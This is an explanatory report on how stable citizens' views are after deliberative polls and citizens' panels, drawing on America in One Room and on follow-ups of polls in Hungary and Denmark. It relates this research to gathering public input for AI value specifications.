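# How stable are the values that citizens' panels and participatory processes elicit?

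## Citizens' panels, public input to AI, and what stability means

A mini-public is a group of ordinary people who learn about a public question, discuss it and then give their view. Organisers usually pick the members by lot, so that the group resembles the population it comes from. Governments use mini-publics on matters from hospital sites to electoral reform, to find out what people want once they have had time to think. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, tracked 716 of these processes in 28 member countries between 1979 and 2023, according to its *Citizen participation and deliberation*.

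AI developers have also started asking the public which principles a model should follow, as Anthropic did in its Collective Constitutional AI project and OpenAI did in a survey about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. They usually ask once. They then train a model on the result, and people use that model for months or years.

People give their view at one moment, but it has its effect over a later period. Suppose a thousand people agree in March that a model should put honesty ahead of tact. If the same people would say the opposite by November, a model that still puts honesty first is following what the public thought in March. How serious this is depends on whether participants give the same answer when researchers ask them again. Their view may hold (persistence), move gradually (drift), or return to its starting point or go past it (reversal).

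Supporters of these methods promise, among other things, that the resulting opinions will last. The British charity Involve, in *The impact of deliberation on participants' opinions*, reports a common expectation that discussion makes opinions more informed, consistent and durable. Hall, Wilson and Newman (2011), in *Evaluating the Short- and Long-term Effects of a Modified Deliberative Poll*, describe stable opinions as one aim of deliberative polling. They add that few researchers had assessed its short-term effects and even fewer its long-term ones.

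### How the processes work

The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in 1988. Organisers survey a random sample of the population, then invite members of the sample to spend a weekend together and send them briefing papers with the arguments on each side. Participants talk in small groups under trained moderators and work out questions, which they put to competing experts and politicians. At the end they answer the original survey again. Participants don't have to reach agreement, and organisers report the percentages before and after. Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* counts more than 150 such polls. It gives the example of South Korea in 2011, where support for continuing humanitarian aid to North Korea regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43% to 78%.

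Fishkin and Luskin (2007) explain in *Deliberative polling* that participants answer three questionnaires, at recruitment, on arrival and at the end of the weekend. The change in answers from the first to the third reflects everything that happened in between, including the reading and arguing that people do at home once they know they are going, while the change from the second to the third covers only the weekend. The basic design does not include a follow-up wave, a later survey that puts the same questions to the same people.

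Members of a citizens' jury or assembly hear from experts and affected groups, weigh the options with a facilitator, then jointly draft recommendations and vote on them. Juries (or panels) and assemblies differ mainly in scale. Using OECD data up to 2020, Česnulaitytė found in *Models of representative deliberative processes* that the average assembly had 90 members and met for 18.8 days over about eleven months, while the average jury or panel had 34 members and met for 4.1 days. Deliberative polls averaged 226 people and 1.6 days. The labels are loose, and Česnulaitytė reclassified five processes called assemblies as juries because of how the organisers had run them.

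Joint texts make stability harder to measure because a recommendation belongs to the group, and after the panel ends researchers can only question its members individually. Writing the text may also shift members' opinions further. In an energy-policy experiment by Kim Strandberg and Kimmo Grönlund, described in *Citizen Panels and Opinion Polls* (Boulianne, Loptson and Kahane, 2018), participants who had to write a shared statement changed their opinions, while those who only voted on options showed no significant change. Some of these texts also have to remain useful for years, such as the advice a panel of 43 Melbourne residents gave the city in 2014 on a ten-year financial plan.

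Participatory budgeting gives residents a say over part of a public budget. The Brazilian city of Porto Alegre began it in 1989, and People Powered's *Participatory budgeting* reports that over 7,000 public budgets have used it since. The GovLab's *Participatory budgeting around the world* finds four steps common to most versions: residents suggest ideas, delegates develop them into spending proposals, residents vote, and the government implements the winners. The Participatory Budgeting Project's *Participatory Budgeting Scoping Kit* (2022) describes the process as an annual cycle, so it has built-in re-elicitation, the repetition of a process to see whether its result still holds. But a different result the next year may mean that people changed their minds, that different people took part, or that the neighbourhood already has its playground and now wants something else.

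An AI value specification is a written statement of the principles that a developer trains or instructs a model to follow. Examples include Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec. Where the public contributes, people typically propose or rate short statements about how a model should behave, and the developer's staff work the well-supported ones into a text. In constitutional AI, a training method, a model compares two draft answers against a written principle, and the developer trains the model towards the draft that fits better. This training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. If public opinion later shifts, amending the document won't change the model's behaviour until the developer trains it again. A principle that the developer supplies as an instruction at the time of use is easier to replace, but someone still has to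 notice that it needs replacing.

### What can change

The claim that the public's view stayed stable can mean quite different things. Suppose 60 of 100 people favour a proposal. Six months later, 20 of those supporters oppose it and 20 of the 40 original opponents support it. The total in favour is still 60, so anyone who looks only at the total will report perfect stability, although 40 people switched sides. The group's result has aggregate stability, but there is little individual stability in its members' views.

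Real deliberations show the same pattern. Hall and colleagues note that in a British deliberative poll on crime, studied by Robert Luskin and colleagues, average attitudes moved by only 3 to 6%, yet on some issues 30 to 40% of participants changed sides. These figures compare the start of the event with its end, so they don't measure whether the changes lasted, but they show that many people can change sides while the average moves little. Hall and colleagues found it puzzling that most researchers had looked only at averages.

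The kind of stability that matters depends on what a developer wants to claim. Unchanged overall support of 60% is enough to claim that a majority backs a principle. But 40 people in every 100 switching their answers counts against a claim that the participants thought the matter through and reached a settled judgement.

A specification also needs an order of priority, because its principles will conflict. A change in support can matter a lot or not at all in practice, depending on whether it alters that order. Suppose 80% of a panel rate privacy as essential and 75% say the same of openness. If both figures fall by ten points, support has weakened but the ranking is the same. If the figures were instead 76% and 75% and then swapped, support would barely have changed, but a developer who follows the ranking strictly would have to reverse the model's behavior wherever the two principles conflict.

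A person's answer can stay the same while the reasons behind it change. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, drew on interviews in which Americans answered policy questions twice, a month apart, and talked about what the questions brought to mind. One man opposed government job guarantees both times. In the first interview he called the idea un-American, but he also spoke of a duty to help the needy. In the second he gave six reasons why people should get ahead on their own and none on the other side. This matters to AI developers because a written principle never covers every case, and staff who have to extend it to a new one need to know why people wanted it.

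Values are broad standards, such as fairness or security, by which people judge many different things. A policy preference is support for a particular measure. Hall and colleagues give the example of two participants who learn the same facts about nuclear power. The one who worries about the climate ends up in favour, and the one who worries about cost ends up against. Learning what a power station costs can thus change a person's policy preference without changing the value behind it. Most studies of mini-publics measure policy preferences, such as views on a waste incinerator or on whether Denmark should adopt the euro. The principles in an AI specification fall between the two: "respect people's autonomy" is close to a value, while "refuse to give dosage advice to minors" is close to a policy. Findings about incinerators apply to principles like the first only by analogy.

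### Measuring how much of a change lasts

A convenient measure of durability is the retention share, the part of the opinion change made during the process that remains at follow-up:

retention share = (follow-up − start) ÷ (end − start)

Suppose 50% of participants support a proposal before the event, 70% at the end of it, and 60% six months later. Support rose by 20 points and 10 of them remain, so the retention share is one half. If support at follow-up is instead 45%, the share is −5 divided by 20, or minus one quarter, because support has fallen below its starting level. A value of 1 means the whole change lasted, 0 means none of it did, and anything above 1 means opinion kept moving in the same direction after the event.

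The retention share depends on which survey counts as the start, and Fishkin and Luskin's three questionnaires offer two candidates. Suppose support is 50% at recruitment, 58% on arrival because people have been reading the briefing papers, 70% at the end and 60% at follow-up. Measured from recruitment, the retention share is 10 divided by 20, or one half. Measured from arrival, it is 2 divided by 12, or one sixth. Both figures are valid, but the first measures how much of the whole change since the invitation lasted, while the second measures this only for the change during the weekend. It would therefore be a mistake to compare the first figure from one study with the second from another.

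A bigger problem is that something else, such as an election campaign or a scandal, may change participants' views between the event and the follow-up. Researchers deal with this by surveying a control group of comparable people who answer the same questions but do not take part. They must then subtract the control group's change from both the numerator and the denominator of the retention share. In the earlier example, participants went from 50% to 70% to 60%. If the control group stood at 50% on the first two occasions and 60% on the third, the participants' remaining gain is 10 minus 10 points, and the true retention share is zero. If the control group had instead fallen to 40% on the third occasion, the participants' raw figures would be the same, but their remaining gain would be 10 plus 10 points, and the event's effect would have lasted in full.

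This correction assumes that participants would have changed in the same way as the control group if they had stayed at home. That is believable when people are randomly assigned, but much less so when volunteers are compared with people who declined to come. Many studies have no control group. Of the ten events that Boulianne and colleagues list in their survey of earlier research designs, five had one. One of the five is the Idaho event that Hall and colleagues studied, but their paper analyses only the people who attended.

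The ratio is also unreliable when the initial change is small. A one-point error at follow-up shifts the retention share by 0.05 if the initial change was 20 points, but by 0.33 if it was 3 points. Errors of more than a point are normal. If 200 people answer twice and 40% of them switch sides for no systematic reason, chance alone will often produce a net change of several points, with a margin of error of about nine points in either direction. A reported retention of 150% on a two-point change is therefore noise, and in such cases the sensible course is to report the three percentages without the ratio.

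Even a well-measured retention share describes only the group as a whole. A share of one half could mean that half of the converts returned to their old view, or that all of them did while some other participants adopted the new view later for reasons of their own. Dropouts can also distort the share, which will be too high if the people who lost interest in the subject are the ones who don't answer the phone six months later.

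### Why a view might last or fade

We should know how stable ordinary answers are before asking whether deliberated views last. People often answer the same question differently on different occasions, even when nothing in particular has happened in between. Political scientists call this response instability.

The classic demonstration of unstable answers to policy questions is Philip Converse's *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964). It used data from Americans who answered the same questions several times over four years, at intervals of about two years. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two consecutive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Converse concluded that large parts of the electorate had no meaningful opinion on these questions and picked an answer to oblige the interviewer.

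Converse also based his argument on the correlations between three rounds of interviews. If people had been changing their minds gradually, answers from the first interview should have predicted answers at the third less well than answers from the second did, because more time had passed. A correlation of 0.6 over two years would fall to about 0.36 over four. Instead, the first interview predicted the third as well as the second did. He argued that only one plausible model fits that pattern, in which a hard core of people never change their position and everyone else answers at random. If a share *h* of the population is settled and the rest toss a coin, the proportion on the same side twice is *h* + (1 − *h*)/2. Setting that equal to 13 in 20 gives *h* = 0.3, so about 30 people in 100 would have a real opinion. Of the other 70, a quarter would give the same answer three times in a row by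 luck and look just as settled.

Converse tested the model on a question about the roles of government and private business in fields like housing and electric power, and it fitted almost perfectly. It fitted other questions less well, which he attributed to a small number of people who had truly changed their minds. He answered the complaint that the questions were simply bad by pointing out that people who had shown a spontaneous interest in a subject gave far steadier answers to the same questions.

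He found that answers to the question on government and private business, the most ideological of the set, were the least stable, so broad principles do not necessarily outlast opinions about particular policies. Loyalty to a political party was much steadier than any view on policy, and among the policy questions the steadier ones concerned jobs and race, which people encountered in their own lives. Familiarity with an issue seems to have mattered more than how fundamental it was. How a chatbot should talk to a user may be remote for some people and, by now, very familiar to others, so it is hard to predict how stable views on AI principles will be.

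If Converse is right, many participants in a mini-public on an unfamiliar subject start with no view on it. Unless the event gives them one, their answers at follow-up should be as random as before, with many people switching answers while the totals stay fairly constant. If the event does give them a view, they should contradict themselves less between the end of the event and the follow-up than a control group does over the same months. Researchers need records of each person's answers to check this.

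Other scholars, among them Christopher Achen, objected that people do have steady attitudes and that vague survey questions measure them badly. Zaller and Feldman accepted neither view. They pointed out that calling half of the variation "error" doesn't explain what produces it. They found about as much instability as Converse had. In two examples from 1980, between 45 and 55% of Americans gave the same answer six months apart, when about 30% would have done so by chance. Zaller and Feldman argued that most people hold conflicting considerations, or reasons to favour one side, about most issues. In their account, people answer a question by averaging over whichever considerations come to mind at that moment, and those they have thought about recently are more likely to come up.

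Their best illustration is a teacher who emphatically wanted more government spending in May, because the schools were in crisis, and wanted cuts in June, because government had grown too big. The teacher gave no sign of being torn on either occasion. This was typical, as people often hold conflicting views without knowing it. Conflict among the thoughts a person voiced within a single interview barely predicted whether their answer would change, but conflict between the thoughts they voiced in different interviews did predict it.

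On this account, answers fluctuate around a centre that can be quite stable. Suppose someone has a large stock of considerations, 80% of which favour one side. If one comes to mind each time they are asked, the probability that they give the same answer on two occasions is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. If three come to mind and the majority decides, it is about 81%, and with nine it is about 96%. This is an argument for deliberation, because a weekend of discussion could make answers much steadier by getting people to consult more of what they already think, without converting anybody. But deliberation can also make answers less stable. Hall and colleagues note that balanced information may leave people ambivalent once they see good arguments on both sides, and someone whose considerations divide evenly is equally likely to give either answer, however many come to mind.

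Zaller and Feldman's theory also gives a reason to distrust the survey at the end of a deliberative event, because people answer it when the arguments they heard are freshest in their minds. Such context can have very large effects. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman recount, 37% of Americans were willing to admit communist reporters to the United States, but 73% were when the interviewer had first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia. So part of the change at an event should disappear by follow-up, as people forget the briefing papers and think about other matters. The part that lasts would come from considerations that were new to people and that they remembered. Answers at follow-up should also depend on that month's news.

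Zaller later judged the core of his model sound but thought his book had given too little weight to opinions that political elites cannot easily shape. People may be unable to put some of these opinions into words when a survey prompts them. Developers who ask people to rate ready-made statements could miss these views however often they ask.

Kasper Hansen and Vibeke Normann Andersen give a more hopeful account in *Deliberative Democracy and the Deliberative Poll on the Euro* (2004), a study of a Danish deliberative poll. In a passage that Boulianne and colleagues quote, they suggest that deliberation may produce "coherent and consistent opinion structures" that resist outside influence. On this account, people who have connected a view to its reasons and heard the case against it will not drop it because of the next headline. Retention should then be close to 1 after subtracting the control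 group's change. Participants should also switch views less than other people do, and the difference should be clearest during a campaign, when others are trying to influence them.

But there are everyday reasons to expect opinion changes to fade. Hall and colleagues suggest that people forget information that seemed compelling on the day and return to their old attitudes. If so, knowledge gains and opinion changes should fade together, and those who remember least at follow-up should have moved back furthest. Hall and colleagues also point out that participants return to their usual friends and news sources. That would pull each participant towards the views of their own circle, and it could happen even to someone who remembers every fact in the briefing. Because participants would move in different directions, the group's total might barely change.

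Hansen and Andersen raised a third possibility, a bandwagon effect. People at an event may move towards the side that seems to be winning, then move back once the event is over. Some designs encourage this by showing participants where the majority stands. At a citizens' panel in Edmonton, Canada, organisers polled members with clickers during the meetings and immediately showed the results on a screen. A bandwagon effect should disappear quickly, well before people forget what they learned, and the participants who moved towards the majority at the event should be the ones who move back.

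These explanations can all be true at once, of different people or of the same person, and researchers cannot use a single retention share to tell them apart. They need a follow-up with knowledge questions as well as opinion questions, records for each individual, and a control group. There are few follow-up studies, and few of those have had all of these features. In 2018 Boulianne and colleagues cited four publications on long-term effects, two of them about the same Danish poll, and concluded that they showed little evidence of lasting change.

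## The America in One Room follow-up surveys

More evidence has appeared since 2018, much of it from America in One Room, a series of national deliberative polls in the United States. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab runs the series with NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. The researchers have surveyed participants from four editions again, between about three months and a year after each event. In at least three of the four, they also surveyed a control group.

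### The 2019 weekend and the return to old positions

The first edition took place in Dallas in September 2019, shortly before the presidential primaries. NORC recruited 523 registered voters for the weekend and a control group of 844 from the same national panel. The participants discussed the economy, immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy in 90-minute sessions, some in groups of about 13 and others in plenary with experts. Before and after the weekend, they rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The control group answered the same questions.

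Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, classed 26 of the 47 proposals as extremely polarised. A proposal qualified if at least 15% of Republicans chose one end of the scale, at least 15% of Democrats chose the other, and most of each party's supporters who took a position were on the same side as their party's extreme. The weekend brought the two parties' average ratings closer together on 20 of the 26. Republicans moved by as much as 40 percentage points on the most hardline immigration proposals, and Democrats did the same on the most ambitious plans for redistribution. The control group's ratings hardly changed.

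*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports follow-up surveys of both groups in July 2020, in the weeks before the November election, and after it. Only the July survey repeated the policy questions. It reached 94% of the participants (491 people), so dropouts can hardly have distorted the result.

The researchers summarised each person's views as the average of that person's answers to the 26 polarised proposals. They first reversed the scale where necessary, so that 0 was always the most liberal answer and 10 the most conservative. The table gives the participants' average score on each occasion and the retention shares calculated from those averages.

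| Issue | Before | End of weekend | July 2020 | Retention share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 | 0.28 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 | 0.16 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 | 0.15 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 | 0.92 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 | change too small |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 | 0.33 |

Within ten months, participants' opinions had mostly moved back on the three issues where they had changed most. Participants had moved more than a point to the left on immigration and kept about a quarter of that change. On foreign policy and the economy they kept about a sixth. Health care appears to be an exception, but the original change was only a quarter of a point, and the pandemic that had begun in the meantime could have changed anyone's opinion of the health system, whether or not they had attended the event in Dallas.

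The overall score in the bottom row is the least informative, because it understates how much views changed over the weekend. Participants moved right on the economy and left on the other four issues, and these changes partly cancel out. Participants also moved closer together, as those who arrived with conservative views tended to move left and those with liberal views tended to move right. By July both groups had gone a good way back towards where they had started. Their feelings about the opposing party, which had warmed in Dallas, had also cooled again.

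These figures describe the participants alone. Their remaining overall change of 0.09 points differs significantly from zero, but Fishkin and colleagues report that the long-term effects "appear to wash out" when compared with the control group's change. CDDRL's *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*, a brief from a Stanford research centre, describes the remaining difference as significant against the control group. Fishkin and colleagues' article is the better authority on its own regressions, and the disagreement is over less than a tenth of a point on a ten-point scale.

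The direction of the reversion is a clue to its cause. Conservatives moved back to the right and liberals to the left, a pattern that random answers would not explain. Both explanations that Hall and colleagues proposed, forgetting and going home to the same friends and news sources, predict it. Fishkin and colleagues also mention both, but they think reversion does no harm to a consultation, whose purpose is to record informed opinion while the arguments are fresh.

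### The effect on voting

The year-long effects often mentioned in descriptions of this experiment concern voting and political engagement. According to the Center for Deliberative Democracy's *America in One Room*, 463 participants and 710 control group members answered the pre-election survey, which asked how closely they followed the campaign, what they thought of the government's handling of Covid and whom they planned to vote for.

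Among participants, 59.5% intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, a gap of 28.2 points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. Participants were also more likely to intend to vote at all (91% versus 86%).

Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to what they call a civic awakening, in which the weekend made people more engaged and their engagement then affected whether and how they voted. Participants followed the campaign more closely than the control group and were more likely to think that they had political opinions worth listening to. By July they were also more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress. They had not known this any better at the end of the weekend, so they must have learned it later, on their own.

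The researchers tested the explanation with causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They first estimated how much taking part changed a step such as people's attention to the campaign, then how much that attention changed the chance of voting among people with the same participation status and similar backgrounds. In the simplest version of the method, multiplying the two estimates gives the part of the effect that passes through attention. If the weekend led 10 more people in every 100 to follow the campaign closely, and following it closely raised a person's chance of voting by 25 percentage points, attention would account for a 2.5-point increase in turnout.

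That is about what the researchers found for attention. The belief that one's opinions are worth hearing accounted for about 1.2 points, and political knowledge for 0.9. These effects were estimated separately and may overlap, so they shouldn't be added up. Each is still a respectable share of the five-point difference in turnout. The results were similar when the researchers included only people whose votes they could confirm in public records.

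The explanation works much less well for the choice of candidate. None of the three measures of engagement had a clear effect on the intention to vote for Biden. Biden's share was almost 15 points higher among participants than in the control group. The only clear route was through the change in policy score over the weekend, which accounted for about 1.8 points, or roughly an eighth of the difference. Among people who began with scores between 3 and 5, just left of the centre, that change accounted for about 5 points.

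It is also odd that an opinion change would influence votes in the autumn when it had mostly disappeared by July. Fishkin and colleagues treat the change as a sign of how deeply a person had deliberated, but they measured it as movement to the left. A participant who thought hard about taxes and moved to the right would count as having deliberated less than one who did not move at all.

Much of the rest of the gap was probably there before anyone got to Dallas. At the first survey, participants' policy scores were already 0.33 points more liberal than the control group's, a larger difference than the 0.27 points they moved over the weekend. The participants also included fewer people without any college education, fewer white people and somewhat fewer Republicans. Fishkin and colleagues show that these differences stayed about the same from survey to survey, and rightly conclude that dropouts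 did not create the gap in voting intention. But differences that existed from the start could also produce a gap without changing.

Their own forecasts support this. They built a statistical model that predicted the control group's votes from its members' 2019 answers, including their party, policy score and opinions of the two candidates. They then used it to predict the participants' votes. The predictions were close for most participants. The model underestimated support for Biden mainly among people who began with policy scores between 3 and 5, especially between 4 and 5. So the weekend may well have affected how some people near the centre voted, but the comparison of 28.2 points with 3.8 greatly exaggerates its effect.

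Another weakness of the mediation analysis is that it assumes nothing else influences both the intermediate step and the vote. Someone who was already becoming interested in politics would have followed the campaign and voted anyway. The results also changed when the researchers used the votes people recalled casting instead of their voting intentions. Believing that one's opinions are worth hearing no longer affected turnout, while attention to the campaign now affected voting for Biden.

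Policy scores predicted votes more strongly among participants than in the control group, which Fishkin and colleagues take as evidence that participants had become better at voting for what they wanted. In the units of their model, the relationship was stronger by 0.92 for scores from before the weekend, 0.78 for scores at the end of it and 1.08 for scores from July. The standard errors are between 0.3 and 0.45, so these estimates are too imprecise to rank. But they give no sign that the opinions participants held at the end of the weekend predicted their later votes better than the opinions they had brought with them.

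Greater engagement does not mean that a person's values have stayed the same. A civic awakening could have made participants' views more stable from then on, since interested people gave steadier answers in Converse's data, but nobody asked the participants about policy again after July.

### Voting reform after three months

A later edition, on democratic reform, had more encouraging results. More than 500 people met by video, on a platform with an automated moderator, to discuss voting rights, how elections are run and alternative electoral systems. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room*, a summary of the follow-up, gives their answers before the event, at its end and about three months later. The figures below are percentages of all participants, and the retention shares are again calculated from them.

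| Proposal or goal | Before | End | Three months later | Retention share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the vote to felons on release | 50 | 65 | 58 | 0.53 |
| Oppose letting parties challenge voters at the polls and during the count | 49 | 72 | 59 | 0.43 |
| Audit a random sample of ballots | 57 | 64 | 64 | 1.00 |
| Make the chief electoral officer non-partisan | 49 | 54 | 54 | 1.00 |
| Use ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | 44 | 53 | 49 | 0.56 |
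| Keep single-member districts | 46 | 40 | 39 | 1.17 |
| Make sure everyone who wants to vote can do so | 75 | 92 | 85 | 0.59 |

The average of the last column, about three quarters, probably overstates how much of the change survives for three months, because the summary includes only proposals on which the change from the first survey to the last was significant compared with the control group's. A proposal that gained 15 points and then lost them all would be left out. If participants had changed their minds about ten proposals, and kept 60% of the change on five of them and none on the other five, a list made this way would suggest a retention share of 0.6, when the true average was 0.3.

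The same filter probably explains why the smallest changes look the most durable. Participants moved by five to seven points on ballot audits, electoral officers and single-member districts, and they kept all of it. If a five-point gain had shrunk to two points, it would have failed the significance test and the proposal would have been left out, whereas a 23-point gain can shrink by more than half and still pass. The larger changes, with retention shares of 0.43 to 0.59, are therefore more informative, though they went through the filter too. The summary gives no percentages for the control group, so nobody can correct the shares for changes in general opinion.

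The last row is the closest item in the list to a value. Almost any American can agree that people who want to vote should be able to, whatever they think about registration rules or voting by felons. Support for this goal faded about as much as support for the large policy changes did, but from a very high level, and a goal with 85% support is not close to losing its majority.

Results for the whole sample can also hide opposite movements within it. Democrats' agreement that ranked-choice voting better reflects the public's views rose from 57% to 71%, then fell back to 60%. Republicans' agreement rose from 33% to 36%, then to 39%. The retention share for the whole sample was still 0.62, even though Democrats had lost most of their gain.

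The figures on partisan challenges are stranger. Republican opposition rose from 31% to 63% and was still at 59% three months later. Opposition in the whole sample was also 59% by then, so Democrats and independents combined must have been at 59% too. If Republicans made up a third of the sample, opposition among the others had risen from 58% to about 76% and then fallen back to 59%. Either Republicans kept nearly all of a large shift while everyone else reversed, or one of the numbers is a misprint.

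The result on engagement resembles the one from 2019. The share of participants who thought their political opinions were worth listening to rose from 65% to 75% and was 74% three months later.

### Climate policy after a year

The 2021 climate edition, also online, had 962 participants and a control group of 661. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2025) report that participants changed their answers significantly on 66 of 72 questions, almost always towards doing more about climate change. The researchers surveyed both groups again in October 2022, shortly before the midterm elections.

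Their article uses this last survey to study voting and the importance people attached to the climate. They found that taking part had no strong overall effect on which party people wanted to control Congress, but that it was associated with a closer link between priorities and party. Among people who rated climate as most important, participants were 10% more likely than the control group to want a Democratic Congress, while among those who did not think it important, they were 23% less likely to. Opinions about crime, which the event had not covered, showed no such difference. This suggests that deliberation helped people connect an issue with a vote, but it provides little evidence about whether they still agreed with the policies they had endorsed a year earlier.

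The researchers did publish average policy scores for the 845 participants and 574 control group members who answered all three surveys. The score covers 27 polarised climate questions, and a lower number means more support for action. Participants' average fell from 3.74 to 3.30 during the event and was back at 3.75 a year later. Without the control group for comparison, this would look like a complete reversal.

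But the control group's score was 3.97 before the event, 3.98 after it and 4.29 a year later. People who had not deliberated became less favourable to climate action over the year, while participants ended where they had begun. The gap between the groups was 0.23 points before the event, 0.68 after it and 0.54 a year later. The gap had therefore grown by 0.45 points just after the event, and 0.31 points of that increase remained a year later, which gives a corrected retention share of about 0.7.

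This is the best evidence in the series that a change in policy views can last, but the participants differed from the control group from the start. They were slightly more favourable to climate action and more of them had been to college, so they might have resisted the control group's drift even if they had not taken part. The researchers also tested the gap between the groups at each survey but published no test of how much it had changed. Still, the result differs considerably from that of 2019, when comparison with the control group removed what was left of the effect. This time the comparison shows an effect that is not visible in the raw averages.

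The youth edition of July 2024 adds very little on this point. It brought together more than 400 first-time voters, and the researchers surveyed them again before and after that year's presidential election. Siu reports "some persistent opinion changes" and a stronger commitment to bipartisan solutions on energy and the environment in a conference abstract, *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters*. She adds that participants still strongly preferred educating young people about social media to regulating their use of it, though they may have already held this preference before the event. The abstract gives no percentages and does not mention a control group.

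### Why the editions differ

Time no doubt explains part of the difference, since people had three months to forget before the democratic reform follow-up and ten before the 2019 one. It can't explain all of it, because climate participants seem to have kept more after a year than the 2019 participants did after ten months.

The amount of time people spent on each subject may matter more. In Dallas they had one weekend for five subjects, or about three hours on each if every subject had one small-group session and one plenary. The climate and democratic reform participants spent a comparable amount of time on a single field. Zaller and Feldman's theory suggests that lasting change comes from new considerations that people remember. If so, people should remember more of these after a longer discussion of one subject. This is a guess, because no edition varied the number of subjects while keeping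 everything else the same.

The choice of proposals may also have mattered. The 2019 score covers only the proposals on which the parties were furthest apart and leaves out the 21 less polarised ones. In Converse's data, party loyalty was much steadier than policy opinions, so one would expect it to exert the strongest pull back towards earlier views on these questions. Few voters, by contrast, are likely to know their party's position on random ballot audits. Yet the climate score also consists of polarised questions, and the effect there seems to have lasted. People may find it easier to keep new views on one partisan issue than on five.

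Fishkin and colleagues put much of the blame on the 2020 campaign, which they call one of the most polarising in recent memory. The control group lived through the same campaign, and its average score changed very little. The campaign could still be responsible, because repeating each party's positions would mostly affect people who had moved away from them, and the control group had not. But the control group's stability makes the campaign's effect hard to distinguish from ordinary forgetting. The climate follow-up also took place during a campaign, though for midterm elections, which attract less attention.

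Some of the difference may come only from what the researchers chose to publish. For 2019 they gave the average on every issue, including those where almost none of the change remained. For democratic reform they listed the changes that had survived, and for the youth edition they have described persistence without numbers. This selection favours good news, though the climate edition is an exception, since an article about voting did not discuss the most relevant result on policy views. Because they cover every issue, the 2019 figures deserve more weight than the democratic reform figures, even though participants spent fewer hours discussing each subject. A full table of the democratic reform proposals, with the control group's answers beside them, would show whether participants in that edition really kept more of their changes.

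## Follow-ups of deliberative polls in Denmark, Hungary, the European Union and Idaho

### Kaposvár, Hungary

Lengyel, Göncz and Vépy-Schlemmer (2015) followed up a small poll held in June 2008 in Kaposvár, a town in south-west Hungary where unemployment was the most pressing local problem. Their paper, *Temporary and Lasting Effects of a Deliberative Event*, reports on all 20 opinion questions, including those on which no change lasted, and compares the answers with a control group's. The researchers first surveyed 1,514 residents of the district, of whom 435 said they were willing to attend and 108 came. Participants spent a weekend discussing jobs, the economy and the European Union in groups of five to ten, and questioned experts. In August 2009, about fourteen months later, the researchers interviewed 90 of them again, along with 96 people who had been interested in the event but hadn't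 attended.

The table gives the percentage of participants who held three of the opinions, with retention shares calculated from those percentages.

| Opinion | Before | End of weekend | A year later | Retention share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government must provide jobs for everyone | 38 | 17 | 43 | −0.24 |
| Everyone in need should receive benefits | 53 | 80 | 59 | 0.22 |
| The government should do more, even if taxes rise | 28 | 34 | 42 | 2.33 |

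Support for a government duty to provide jobs fell by more than half over the weekend, but a year later it was higher than before the weekend. Sympathy for people in need rose steeply, then fell most of the way back. The control group's answers to both questions changed little between 2008 and 2009, so Lengyel and colleagues conclude that the weekend changed people's minds, but only temporarily.

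Support for a larger government role kept growing after the event, but the control group also moved significantly in the same direction without having discussed anything. The researchers therefore attribute the change, which would otherwise be the study's most durable result, to the general mood. Hungary was in a severe economic crisis by the spring of 2009.

Participants' answers had changed significantly on half of the 20 questions by the end of the weekend, and on a quarter of them a year later. After comparing participants with a control group, Lengyel and colleagues attribute only two lasting effects to deliberation. The first was on the share of tax revenue that participants wanted the EU to distribute, which rose from 10% to 23% over the weekend and was 19% a year later, while the control group's figure went from 15% to 16%. The second was on support for open markets, which rose among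 participants during the event and then returned to roughly its original level, while the control group grew more sceptical. As in the climate edition of America in One Room, this effect is visible only in comparison with the control group.

Even these two changes are doubtful. The researchers counted a change as significant if one that large would occur by chance less than 10% of the time, so about two of the 20 questions would show a significant change by chance alone. Participants had also started well below the control group on the EU's share of taxes, and unusually low answers tend to rise when people answer again.

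To find out who had changed most, the researchers added up the size of each person's changes on all 20 questions, regardless of direction. At the event, men changed more than women, and unemployed people changed less than others. A year later, neither difference was significant, but graduates had changed somewhat less than everyone else. By far the best predictor of a large change over the year was a large change at the event. This may not show that the changes persisted, because the researchers measured both from the same first survey. Someone who answered that survey carelessly would seem to have changed a lot on both occasions.

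Participants' answers changed no more over the year than the control group's. Lengyel and colleagues call this their most important finding, but a measure of total change counts random switching as well as real changes of mind. It could miss a lasting effect if participants changed their answers for good reasons while the control group was merely inconsistent.

### Denmark's poll on the euro

Danish participants retained the facts they had learned much better than the moderate opinions they had formed. Stanford University's *How Deliberation Makes Better Citizens* (2007) dates their poll to 27 August 2000, a month before the country voted on whether to adopt the euro. Andersen and Hansen (2002), in *Deliberativt demokrati og den nationale folkehøring om euroen*, report that 364 people attended for a weekend. The researchers interviewed them at recruitment, on arrival, at the end and about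 three months later, when they reached 355 of the participants. By then voters had rejected the euro. The researchers also surveyed 1,005 other Danes, but only at the time of the event, so there is no control group for the follow-up.

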